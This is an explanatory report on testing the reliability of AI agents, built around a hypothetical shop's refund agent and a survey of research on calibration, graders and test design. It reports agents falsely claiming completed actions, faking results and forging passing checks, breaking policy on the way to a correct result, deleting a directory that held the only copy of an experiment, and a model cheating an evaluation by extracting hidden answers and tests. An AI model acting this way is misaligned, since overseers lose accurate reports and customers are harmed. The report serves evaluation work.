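Agreement between runs can't reveal an error that the agent makes every time. Suppose the shop's policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, but the agent always counts from the order date. A customer who ordered 35 days ago and received the parcel 28 days ago is entitled to a refund. The agent refuses it in all ten runs, so the runs agree perfectly.

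In Mehta's experiment, the agent was consistent but wrong on 5.5–10% of the questions, depending on the model. These consistent errors made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, even though Claude was more accurate. If a refund agent made 100 errors a month and had the same share as Claude, a check for agreement would miss 61 of them. However, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong on the hardest questions were correct but written slightly differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

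The shopping tasks in *GraphACM* have the same problem. Every run follows much the same path of searching, opening a product, choosing the options and buying. An agent can therefore buy the wrong product consistently, and on some tasks all ten runs failed even though they were very similar. AUROC was only 0.64–0.72 on these tasks, compared with 0.91–0.96 on the household tasks.

Even when agreement identifies errors, it may not help fix them. Sethi gave a small model 30 household tasks in a text game. A checker reworded each prompt three times, and if fewer than half of the answers to the new versions matched the original answer, it replaced the original with a new attempt. Agreement separated successes from failures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. But the model succeeded on the same 11 tasks with or without the checker, and used more than four times as many calls with it. If a model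 can't do a task, a second attempt will usually fail too. The refund agent that miscounts the days needs corrected instructions or a person who knows the policy.

### Signals from inside the model and from the whole run

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, to produce each word. These may contain information about an error that doesn't show in the text. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, took the activations at the end of each action, averaged them over the run, and compressed the average to 64 numbers. They fitted a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to predict from those numbers whether a run succeeded, and tested it on runs not used to fit it.

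For the largest of the three models, AUROC was 0.81 on command-line tasks, 0.84 on database queries and 0.71 on Python programs, compared with 0.63, 0.62 and 0.56 for recalibrated word probabilities from the same runs. For another of the models, the word probabilities on Python tasks had a calibration error of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52, so a predictor can in practice be almost perfectly calibrated and still almost useless.

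Mammen and colleagues tested only small models with public weights, and did not compare their method with the models' stated confidence. A company that pays to use a commercial model usually can't use this method because it has no access to the model's activations.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) estimates an agent's probability of success using only the probability that the model gave to each word it wrote, which some providers make available. It calculates 48 features of the whole run from these word probabilities, then combines the features using logistic regression. These describe how confidence changes from one step to the next, how much it varies within a step, how the first and last steps went, and how long the run was.

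| Calibration error / AUROC | Simple factual questions | Graduate-level science questions | Very hard expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Features of the whole run | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

Calibration improved greatly, but discrimination improved much less, especially on the hardest questions. This method is therefore more useful for estimating how many answers are wrong than for identifying which ones are.

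Lin and colleagues show why multiplying an agent's confidence at each step can give the wrong confidence for the whole task, even if every step is perfectly calibrated. Say the refund agent finds the right order 95% of the time and calculates the right amount 95% of the time. Multiplying gives 90.25%, but the agent is right 95% of the time if both errors always come from the same misread message, and 90% of the time if they never happen together. The difference is small for two steps but can grow with the number of steps, and you can't tell from the confidence at each step how often the errors happen together.

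### Newer models

There is evidence that models are getting better at judging their own success. In a simpler test by Barkan and colleagues, models predicted whether they would succeed on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before, and discrimination also appeared to be improving, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Rabanser and colleagues find that calibration is clearly better in recent models, though discrimination has not kept pace. In *GraphACM*, which used models from 2026, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.769. This is far above the 0.51–0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues measured after agents finished the work, but the tasks were also very different.

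Some of the improvement in calibration may come from models getting better at the tasks. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro predicted success with 99% confidence on average and succeeded 22% of the time. If a later model is just as confident but succeeds 99% of the time, it is well calibrated, even if it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. That would also explain why discrimination lags behind calibration. For the refund agent, the higher success rate matters most, but the owner still wouldn't know which refunds to check.

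### Measuring confidence on the workload

The owner can find out what the agent's confidence is worth by asking for it on requests whose correct result is already known. Suppose the shop runs the agent on 1,000 past requests, in a copy of its database, and gets these results:

| Stated confidence | Requests | Wrong | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% or more | 900 | 5 | 99.4% |
| Below 98% | 100 | 25 | 75% |

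A confidence of 98% or more is now useful evidence that a run is correct. It occurs in 92% of correct runs and 17% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 5.5. The ratio was 1.03 for a well-written reply and 1.4 to 1.6 for approval by the experts in the earlier experiments. The shop could approve refunds at that confidence and send the rest to a person. The exact number the agent gives the doubtful cases, whether 90% or 60%, doesn't matter as long as it is lower than the numbers it gives the others.

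If the owner also wants to recalibrate the confidence numbers, they must use different requests for fitting and for checking, or the result will look better than it is. *EmbodiedMonitor* keeps all the examples from one task on the same side of this split. The shop should likewise keep all the messages about one order together.

A good agent makes few errors, so it is hard to measure how well its confidence predicts them. When Sethi compared confidence signals on 60 arithmetic answers, only four of the answers were wrong, and the 95% interval for the best signal's AUROC ran from 0.475 to 1. An agent that is right 99% of the time makes about ten errors in 1,000 requests, which is still too few for a precise estimate. The owner may therefore know that the agent is accurate well before having enough errors to judge its confidence.

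Results from someone else's tasks are a poor substitute for results from your own. When Zhang and colleagues fitted their method to simple factual questions, it worked as well on similar questions as a version fitted directly to them. On graduate-level science questions, however, its calibration error was 0.304, against 0.102 for a version fitted directly. Fitting the method to seven varied sets of questions at once helped. On an unfamiliar set of assistant tasks, that version had a slightly lower calibration error than one fitted to the tasks themselves (0.118 against 0.142), but it separated successes from failures less well (0.647 against 0.686).

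The figures in the shop's table therefore apply only to its current mix of requests, model and way of asking for confidence. If the shop starts selling gift cards, the agent may report 98% confidence on those requests too, but the owner will have to check a new set of results before relying on that figure.

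## Why a run without errors may still have failed

An owner may reasonably trust a run's log more than the agent's prose or stated confidence, because the log contains what the tools returned as well as what the model wrote. But even if the log shows that every tool call worked and nothing crashed, the agent may not have done the work.

Take a customer who has returned a $40 kettle and wants the money back. The refund agent does the following:

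1. It looks up the order. The database returns a $40 card payment and a delivery date 12 days ago.
2. It searches the refund policy, which allows a full refund within 30 days.
3. It calls the tool that calculates refunds, which returns "eligible, $40.00".
4. It adds the note "refund of $40 issued" to the customer's support ticket and marks the ticket as solved.
5. It tells the customer that the money will reach the card within five days.

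All four tool calls were valid, and none returned an error. But the agent calculated the refund without ever calling the tool that pays it, so the payment records contain no refund. The shop will probably find out when the customer complains. This is a *false success*, in which the agent reports that it completed the task but the end state shows that it didn't.

A log like this one can hide four kinds of failure:

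- The end state is wrong. For example, the agent refunds $40 when the policy allows only $14, and the payment tool accepts any amount up to the price of the order.
- The agent never takes a required action, as with the kettle.
- The end state is right, but the agent broke a rule to reach it. It might refund the correct $40 without first checking who the customer is.
- The agent fakes the result. It might need a payment reference to close the ticket, and type in an invented one.

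A missing action usually leaves the end state wrong too, but it is easier to find because the log lacks a call that should be there.

### Claims of work that never happened

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines how common false success is, using 9,876 recorded runs by eight model families from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent failed the task in 1,730 of these runs.

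Advani sorted these failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. "Successfully" or "has been processed" counted as a claim of completion, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. A message with only claims was a false success, one with only admissions was an honest failure, and one with both or neither was ambiguous. The search found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

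| | Runs | Failures | False successes | Honest failures | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Retail is the closest to the shop's work. About 12% of the claims of completion in retail runs were false if every successful run ended with one, and a higher share if some did not.

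False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, and it tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking.

In telecom, the simulated customer can also use tools and see whether the phone works again. If the agent claims a repair it hasn't made, the customer may notice and tell it before the conversation ends. That could explain the 3%, but the figure is based on only 15 false successes in one domain, and repairing a phone connection also differs from issuing a refund in other ways.

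The phrase matching is crude. It also can't identify which action a claim refers to. If an agent truthfully reports that it cancelled an order but doesn't change the customer's address as asked, its message may count as a false success. Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5%, but that sample left out the ambiguous cases.

A second set of runs avoids this problem. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps such as email and payments, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani excluded runs with no such entry and two agent designs that always write "success". Of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agent wrote "success" in 1,425 (76%). False success therefore isn't just a product of phrase matching. But the 76% isn't an estimate of how often current agents falsely report success, because of these exclusions and because the agents used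 models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o.

### Finding false successes by reading the run

Many companies have a second language model read each run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested this with five judge models and five prompts. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, reached an AUROC of 0.64 at separating false successes from real ones. No configuration exceeded 0.65, even when the judges had the full task specification. The judges also rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes, so a confident ending apparently misled them much as it misleads people.

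A much simpler program did better. It counts words and pairs of words in the run, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and uses decision trees to combine the counts. On tasks absent from its training data, its AUROC was 0.83.

Advani also reports that when each method flags a tenth of the runs for review, the program finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This exaggerates the difference, because false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the program's test but nearly half of those in the judge's test. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs could have found only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

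The judge models are now old. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on a related task, deciding whether a programming run contained a mistake that human annotators had marked. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the runs with a mistake, but also about 55% of the runs without one. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed two thirds of the runs with a mistake.

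The word-counting program wouldn't solve the shop's problem either. If 7% of 2,000 runs were false successes, reviewing the 200 most suspicious runs would find about 100 of the 140 and leave 40, twice as many as the shop can tolerate. The shop would also have to train the program separately for each kind of work, because its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. A single query of the payment records, by contrast, would find every missing refund.

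### Clean endings in business workflows

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives another example of a false success. A hotel guest asks for a quiet room away from the lifts. The agent checks the reservation and says it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty.

ThinkingBox is a test environment that catches such cases by inspecting the records. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it to run 18 models on 507 tasks, 20 times each. The tasks come from five fictional companies: a shop, a hotel-booking service, a car insurer, a bank's IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. Every run starts from the same records, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions. After each run, a program compares the whole database with the expected one, so both unwanted and missing changes count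 as failures.

In one insurance run, a customer asked for more time to pay an overdue $210. The rules allowed two extensions in 12 months. The agent looked up the customer's history, which showed two extensions, and granted a third. Every call that changed a record succeeded, and the agent wrote in its closing message that the account now had three.

To find out how many failures look like successes, Li and colleagues took 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models and applied three increasingly strict tests to their logs:

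| What the log contains | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A normal ending with a closing message | 85% |
| The same, and at least one call that changes records | 81% |
| The same, and no error in the last tool result | 67% |

Another 41,827 runs in the comparison succeeded. Even if all of them passed the strictest test, a run that passed had at most a 44% chance of being correct, compared with 34% for any run. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1/0.67, or about 1.5, similar to that of expert approval in the earlier experiments. With that ratio, passing the test would raise the chance that a refund agent's run is correct from 90% to about 93%.

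Some of these runs contained errors, because the strictest test checks only the last tool result. On average across 14 models, 80% of failures involved an error or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from. One agent tried to upgrade an employee's access, got an error because the employee already had a lower level of access, and then told the employee that it had made the upgrade. Someone reading the whole log could have caught this.

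But an alarm triggered by any error would also go off in many successful runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.7 tool errors per run and still succeeded in two thirds of its runs, so it presumably corrected many of those errors. The remaining fifth of failures contained no unrecovered error, and half of those failures were wrong updates, like the third extension.

The database comparison was more informative. Of the failed runs, 78% left a wrong value in some record, 25% omitted a required change, and 43% made a change that the task didn't call for (a run could do all three). An owner who only checks that a refund exists would miss a second refund on the same order.

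Running every task 20 times also exposed how unstable the results were:

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in a single run | 66.5% | 65.4% | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 runs | 241 | 128 | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks solved in some runs | 160 | 334 | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks solved in none | 106 | 45 | 147 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same success rate, but GPT-5.4 was inconsistent on twice as many tasks. For most tasks, one correct run by GPT-5.4 or Kimi K3 was no guarantee that the next would be correct. (How many correct runs would be enough is a statistical question that comes later.)

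The scores don't measure how often office agents fail in general. The tasks are synthetic, each has only one accepted end state, and most models ran at medium reasoning effort with a cap on the length of each response. Li and colleagues also count system faults as failures, whereas OpenEnv, which offers the same benchmark through Hugging Face, reports them separately, according to its documentation.

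For 477 of the 507 tasks, the grader doesn't check what the agent tells the user, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly still passes.

### Correct results reached by breaking the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for problems in the runs that a benchmark counts as successes. They ran three models on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, four times per task. They then gave GPT-5 each run, the policy and the expected actions, and had it check whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. They called a success that failed any of these six checks a "corrupt success".

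| Success rate: by end state / with no violation | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 79% / 58% | 61% / 27% | 68% / 16% |
| Airline | 60% / 44% | 48% / 30% | 40% / 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes involved violations, depending on the model and the domain. On the shop tasks, Mistral Large 3 scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking when only the end state was judged, but lower when violations also counted.

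In one airline run, a customer with a regular account insisted that they were a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up the account, which was listed as "regular", and transferred the case to a human colleague with a note describing the customer as a Gold member. The run passed because the expected outcome was an unchanged database. The colleague might then have paid compensation that the customer wasn't due.

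In another case, a customer wanted the refund for a flight change to go to a travel certificate. The system rejected the certificate, and Kimi K2 Thinking switched to a gift card without asking, which happened to be the payment method in the expected end state. The agent had also told the customer that a flight leaving at 11 pm would leave at 5 pm.

Most violations were mistakes such as misstating a baggage allowance, which are less serious than doing something forbidden. The method gives every violation the same weight, so the range of 27% to 78% overstates the share of successes in which an agent did something forbidden. Cao and colleagues examined all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks by hand and counted 50 that involved an action or decision that broke the policy.

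They confirmed 94–95% of the judge's verdicts in those 131 cases, which looks much better than how Advani's judges did. But a check of flagged runs can't show how many violations the judge missed. The simulator also caused a few of the confirmed cases. In one, the simulated customer confirmed a booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent couldn't make the booking.

### Faked results and hidden damage

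While reading long runs, Rahman and colleagues unexpectedly found agents faking their results. Some agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended, science-style tasks, where no automatic test would expose it. Faking is a smaller risk with refunds than in work whose only product is a report, because a refund has a payment record that the agent can't easily forge. The risk grows if the shop relies on ticket notes, which the agent writes itself.

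The same researchers searched for destructive actions, including in runs where the agent had solved its task. In one, the disk was full, so the agent deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark recorded a success because it checked only the requested work.

Only 3 or 14 of roughly 1,150 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. But unsafe actions are hard to find in a log. Of the 65 that one judge identified across all runs, a search for suspicious commands would have missed 77%, and the agent acknowledged a risk in only 3%.

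### How feedback from the environment helps

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake seems to depend heavily on the feedback its tools return afterwards. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs, most of them on command-line tasks, which they call computer use, or programming tasks from the SWE-bench family. In each run, annotators marked the first mistake, meaning a step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution.

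Programming agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of the runs that contained one, yet solved 72% of those tasks. Command-line agents usually noticed theirs but solved only 19%.

The researchers attribute this to feedback. When a programming agent breaks something, a test fails or the program stops with a message that points to the faulty line, and once the agent fixes the fault, the test passes. On a command line, the output shows whether a command ran, but often not whether the result is what the user wanted. The agent may therefore detect a problem but have no way to check whether its next attempt fixed it.

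Within each group, recovery rates differed by at most two percentage points between agents that noticed their mistake and agents that didn't. This fits the idea that noticing a mistake helps little without a way to check the fix.

But the comparison doesn't prove this, because the researchers didn't vary the feedback while keeping the tasks the same. They call the contrast between domains directional. First mistakes also came earlier on the command line, at a median of step 7 compared with step 14, and may have been harder to undo.

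Early feedback matters because mistakes lead to more mistakes. In programming, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. On the command line, the figures were 5% and 58%. Even so, the last step looked correct in 71% of failed programming runs and 88% of failed command-line runs.

The shop could give its agent better feedback by having the scaffold fetch the payment record after each refund, return it to the agent, and keep the ticket open if there is no payment. That would have caught the missing refund for the kettle. It wouldn't help the agent that counts the 30 days from the order date, because that agent intends to pay nothing and the record would confirm that. To catch that mistake, the feedback would have to include a separate calculation of what the policy requires, much as a programmer's test contains the right answer.

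### What a log does establish

A complete log shows which tools the agent called, in what order, with what inputs, and what each call returned. This is enough to prove some failures. For example, if only one tool can pay refunds and the agent never called it, the agent didn't pay a refund, even if it told the customer it had.

The end state can be wrong even when the log shows no errors. A payment tool may return "accepted" for a transfer that the bank rejects an hour later, or the agent may make a valid call with the wrong amount. The owner has to compare the payment records with what the policy required for that customer and check that nothing else changed. The reliability of this check depends on how the grader is designed.

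The end state can't show whether the agent followed rules about how to do the task, such as checking the customer's identity first. The log is often the only evidence of that. The owner also has to compare the agent's messages with the records, because telling a customer the wrong amount or date causes a problem even if the payment is correct.

A broken rule matters even if the refund was right, because the agent will probably handle other requests in the same way. An agent that skips the identity check would get full marks on a test with only genuine customers, where skipping it does no harm, but it would also pay a refund to an impostor.

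## Building a test set that represents the work

A test can only reveal failures on the kinds of case it contains, so the owner has to choose cases that match the work the agent will get, including the awkward ones.

### The operational profile

Software engineers faced this problem well before language models. In 1993 John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, described the *operational profile*, a list of all the operations users perform with a program and how likely each one is. StickyMinds' *more reliable software faster and cheaper* defines an operation as a major task that returns control to the system when it is complete. Musa (1999) gives part of the profile of a telephone product, in which 18% of operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17% are unanswered voice calls without a pager, and 15% are fax calls. If testers draw their cases in these proportions, the failure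 rate in the test estimates the failure rate in use.

Testers who hunt for faults learn something different from those who use a representative test. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent ten over the same 50 years. Zhao compares fault-hunting to a driving lesson, in which the instructor repeats whatever the learner does badly, and a representative test to the driving exam.

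The owner writes a profile for the refund agent by listing the kinds of request and counting how often each occurs in the shop's log. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends grouping tasks of about equal difficulty, based on features such as the type of task and the evidence available. Zhao adds that an agent's profile must also cover the state of its tools and its permissions. Requests that arrive while the payment service is down may need a separate entry.

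Suppose the shop gets just two kinds of request. Nine-tenths are routine, and in the rest the customer disputes something, for example by saying that the parcel never arrived.

| | Requests a month | Success rate | Errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,800 | 99.5% | 9 |
| Disputed | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| All | 2,000 | 97.55% | 49 |

The overall rate is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 80% = 97.55%, so the agent makes more than twice as many errors as the shop can tolerate. A test of routine requests alone would give 99.5%, and the owner would expect only ten errors a month. To reach 99% overall without improving on routine requests, the agent would have to get 94.5% of disputed requests right. The shop could instead send all disputed requests to a person, if the scaffold can recognise them.

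The 10% share is also an estimate. If the owner found 10 disputed requests in a log of 100, the true share could plausibly be between 5% and 18%, and the overall success rate between about 96% and 98.5%. With 200 disputed requests in a log of 2,000, the range for the success rate narrows to about 97.3–97.8%. The method in *More Agents, More Reliable?* includes this uncertainty in the final claim.

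### Testing rare and costly cases more often

A proportional sample contains few of the cases that cause the most trouble. Of 400 requests drawn at random, only about 40 will be disputed. If one request in 500 comes from a thief using someone else's order number, the sample has a 45% chance of containing no such requests.

The usual solution is *stratified sampling*. The owner decides how many cases to draw from each kind, takes more of the rare and costly ones, and afterwards weights the results by real frequency:

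> reliability = Σ (share of the workload × success rate), summed over all kinds of task

Say the owner tests 200 routine and 200 disputed requests, and the agent gets 199 of the routine ones and 160 of the disputed ones right. The raw score is 359 out of 400, or 89.75%. This underestimates the agent's success rate on the real work, because disputed requests make up half the test but only a tenth of the work. Weighting the two success rates by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 97.55% again.

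In this example, oversampling disputed requests also makes the estimates more precise. With 360 routine and 40 disputed cases, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 6.3 percentage points for disputed requests and 0.7 points overall. With 200 of each, these fall to 2.8 and 0.5 points. With 40 routine and 360 disputed cases, however, the overall standard error rises to 1.0 point, because nine tenths of the overall result then depends on the 40 routine cases.

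*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared sampling methods on a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. On one dataset, 200 randomly chosen tests found about 17 errors on average. When the researchers favoured reviews on which the model was unsure, 200 tests found about 85. The second method is much better for finding faults, but its uncorrected results would suggest an accuracy of 57%, when the true figure was 92%.

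More elaborate sampling doesn't always give a better estimate. A stratified method that grouped reviews by the model's uncertainty often estimated accuracy less well than plain random sampling. As Zhao points out, weighting can't make up for a kind of task that the test leaves out.

### Turning past requests into test cases

The shop's history is the best source of cases. The owner should draw at random from all the requests that came in during a recent period, because a sample of solved tickets would miss the customers who gave up and the requests that went to a manager. Each case is a whole request, which may take several messages, so the owner has to decide in advance when a request ends and how to count a customer who stops replying.

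The next step is to remove whatever reveals the answer. A closed ticket usually includes the employee's decision, and the payment records include the refund. So the owner has to restore the database to its state when the request arrived, and check that none of the agent's tools can reach later records. This includes any tool that searches old tickets, which is easy to overlook.

The test also needs cases in which the agent should refuse, ask a question or hand over to a person. If every customer in the test is owed a full refund, an agent that refunds everyone in full will get a perfect score. The owner should include late returns, messages too vague to act on, and requests that the policy reserves for a manager. Handing over a routine request should count as a failure, or at least be recorded separately, so that an agent can't score 100% by handing over everything.

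Models can differ in how often they decline to answer. Zhao cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on older models, in which those trained to follow instructions were right more often than those without that training, but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. An overall accuracy figure would not show the last two differences.

People who know the refund policy then settle the correct outcome of each case, ideally two of them working separately, before any agent has tried it. They shouldn't simply copy what the shop did at the time. If employees got 2% of past requests wrong and the test repeats their decisions, a perfect agent will score 98% and fail. (Published benchmarks have grading errors of this kind too.)

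Finally, the owner splits the cases into a development set and a *held-out* set. The owner uses the development set to write prompts, fix tools and choose thresholds. Nobody uses the held-out set until the prompts, tools and thresholds are final.

Without held-out cases, the owner can choose a prompt that scored well by luck. Suppose the owner tries 20 versions of a prompt on the same 200 cases, and each version has a true success rate of 97.5%. If their errors are independent, at least one version will more likely than not score 99.5% or better. On new cases, that version will probably score closer to 97.5%.

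Once the owner changes the agent in response to failures on held-out cases, those cases become development cases. The next test needs fresh ones, so it makes sense to keep some in reserve.

### Why a benchmark score does not transfer

Looking up a model's score on a public benchmark is much easier than building such a test, but the score reflects the benchmark's own mix of tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose work is nine tenths like the first set could expect about 87%, and one with the opposite mix about 59%. The paper simulated its mixes from benchmarks, so a user would still need to find the real mix for their own work.

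The best-known general measure of agents is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by timing people who attempt it, and runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

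METR's time horizon measures capability at a 50% success rate, so a week-long horizon doesn't show that a model can reliably handle a five-minute refund. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring those would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with complete instructions and a result that a program can check, whereas the right decision on a refund may depend on what a customer means by "it never worked". METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The choice of tasks matters even within software. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks,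 some models' estimated horizons changed, which METR (2026) attributes mainly to the new set and random noise.

Shorter tasks aren't necessarily easier for an agent. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. If a refund takes an employee only five minutes, that is therefore weak evidence that it will be easy for an agent.

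Models do worse when feedback is slow or unclear. METR's November update included work that no program can score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal notes that METR had few such tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

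Benchmarks of professional work come closer to measuring what employers want to know. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with internal data from two AI companies. On the companies' own work, the horizon at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment) and nine minutes at Google. The estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the METR figures from a general capability index and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from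 its employees than on METR's original ones, which is consistent with the direction of the gap.

Refunds have clear rules and records to check against, so an agent that isn't good enough for research at Epoch may still handle them well. A high benchmark score is a good reason to try a model on refunds, but the shop still has to measure the success rate on its own requests.

### When an agent has an unfair advantage

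An agent can score better on a test than it will in use if its model was trained on the test. This is called *contamination*, and public benchmarks are especially prone to it because their questions and answers often end up on websites that developers collect for training. The shop's private tickets are safer, especially those written after the model's training ended. But tickets the shop has sent to a provider that trains on customer data may be contaminated too.

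An agent can also find the answers during the test, and one with web access may come across a published solution. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer in one task and used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests in another. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold, and its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with detected cheating. The shop should keep the correct outcomes on a system the agent can't reach, and read some of the successful runs.

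A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave more carefully than usual. Obvious clues include customers called "Test User", round prices and order numbers that start at 1. Real requests contain fewer clues, as long as realistic substitutes replace the customers' personal details. The owner can also let the agent propose refunds for live requests while employees still make the decisions. If the agent does clearly worse on live requests than on similar test cases, the test is probably too easy or too recognisable.

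### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the agent and one mix of requests, and both will change. Zhao cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart.

| What changed | What the owner should do |
|---|---|
| The model version, including an update behind an undated name | Run the full test again on held-out cases |
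| A prompt, a tool or the agent's permissions | Test the kinds of request it could affect, or all of them if that is unclear |
| The refund policy | Settle the correct outcomes again, then rerun the affected cases |
| The mix of familiar requests | Recalculate the overall rate with the new shares |
| A new kind of request, such as gift cards | Add cases of that kind and test them |
| The grader or its rules | Grade the saved runs again |

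A change in the mix of requests is the easiest to deal with, because the owner already has a success rate for each kind. If disputed requests rise from 10% to 20% after the holidays, the overall rate falls to 0.8 × 99.5% + 0.2 × 80% = 95.6%, or 88 errors in 2,000 requests. This calculation works only if the requests within each kind are as difficult as before. If customers start to dispute refunds for new reasons, the success rate on disputed requests may no longer be 80%, and the owner needs to draw new cases.

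Running the full test after every small change is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compares cheaper ways to retest a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The most accurate method chose questions adaptively. With 200 questions, 38.5% of a full run, its estimate differed from the full score by 1.03 percentage points on average. They instead deployed a fixed subset of questions with a range of difficulties because it was easier to operate.

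An error of about one point would use up the shop's entire allowance. A small subset could show within an hour or so that a new prompt has broken something badly, but the owner would still need the full test to claim 99%. The workload can change even when the agent doesn't, so the owner should also set a date for the next review and compare the mix of incoming requests with the profile each month.

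## Deciding whether the work is correct

Once the shop has a test set, it needs a *grader* to decide which runs meet the success criterion. The grader can be a program, a person or another model. It makes a *false acceptance* when it passes incorrect work and a *false rejection* when it fails correct work. False acceptances raise the agent's score and false rejections lower it, so the errors can happen to cancel out and leave the score about right even if the grader gets many runs wrong.

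### Comparing end states

For refunds, the obvious grader is a program that compares the payment records after a run with the records the policy requires. The agent's prose can't affect the grade, but the program checks only what its author thought to check.

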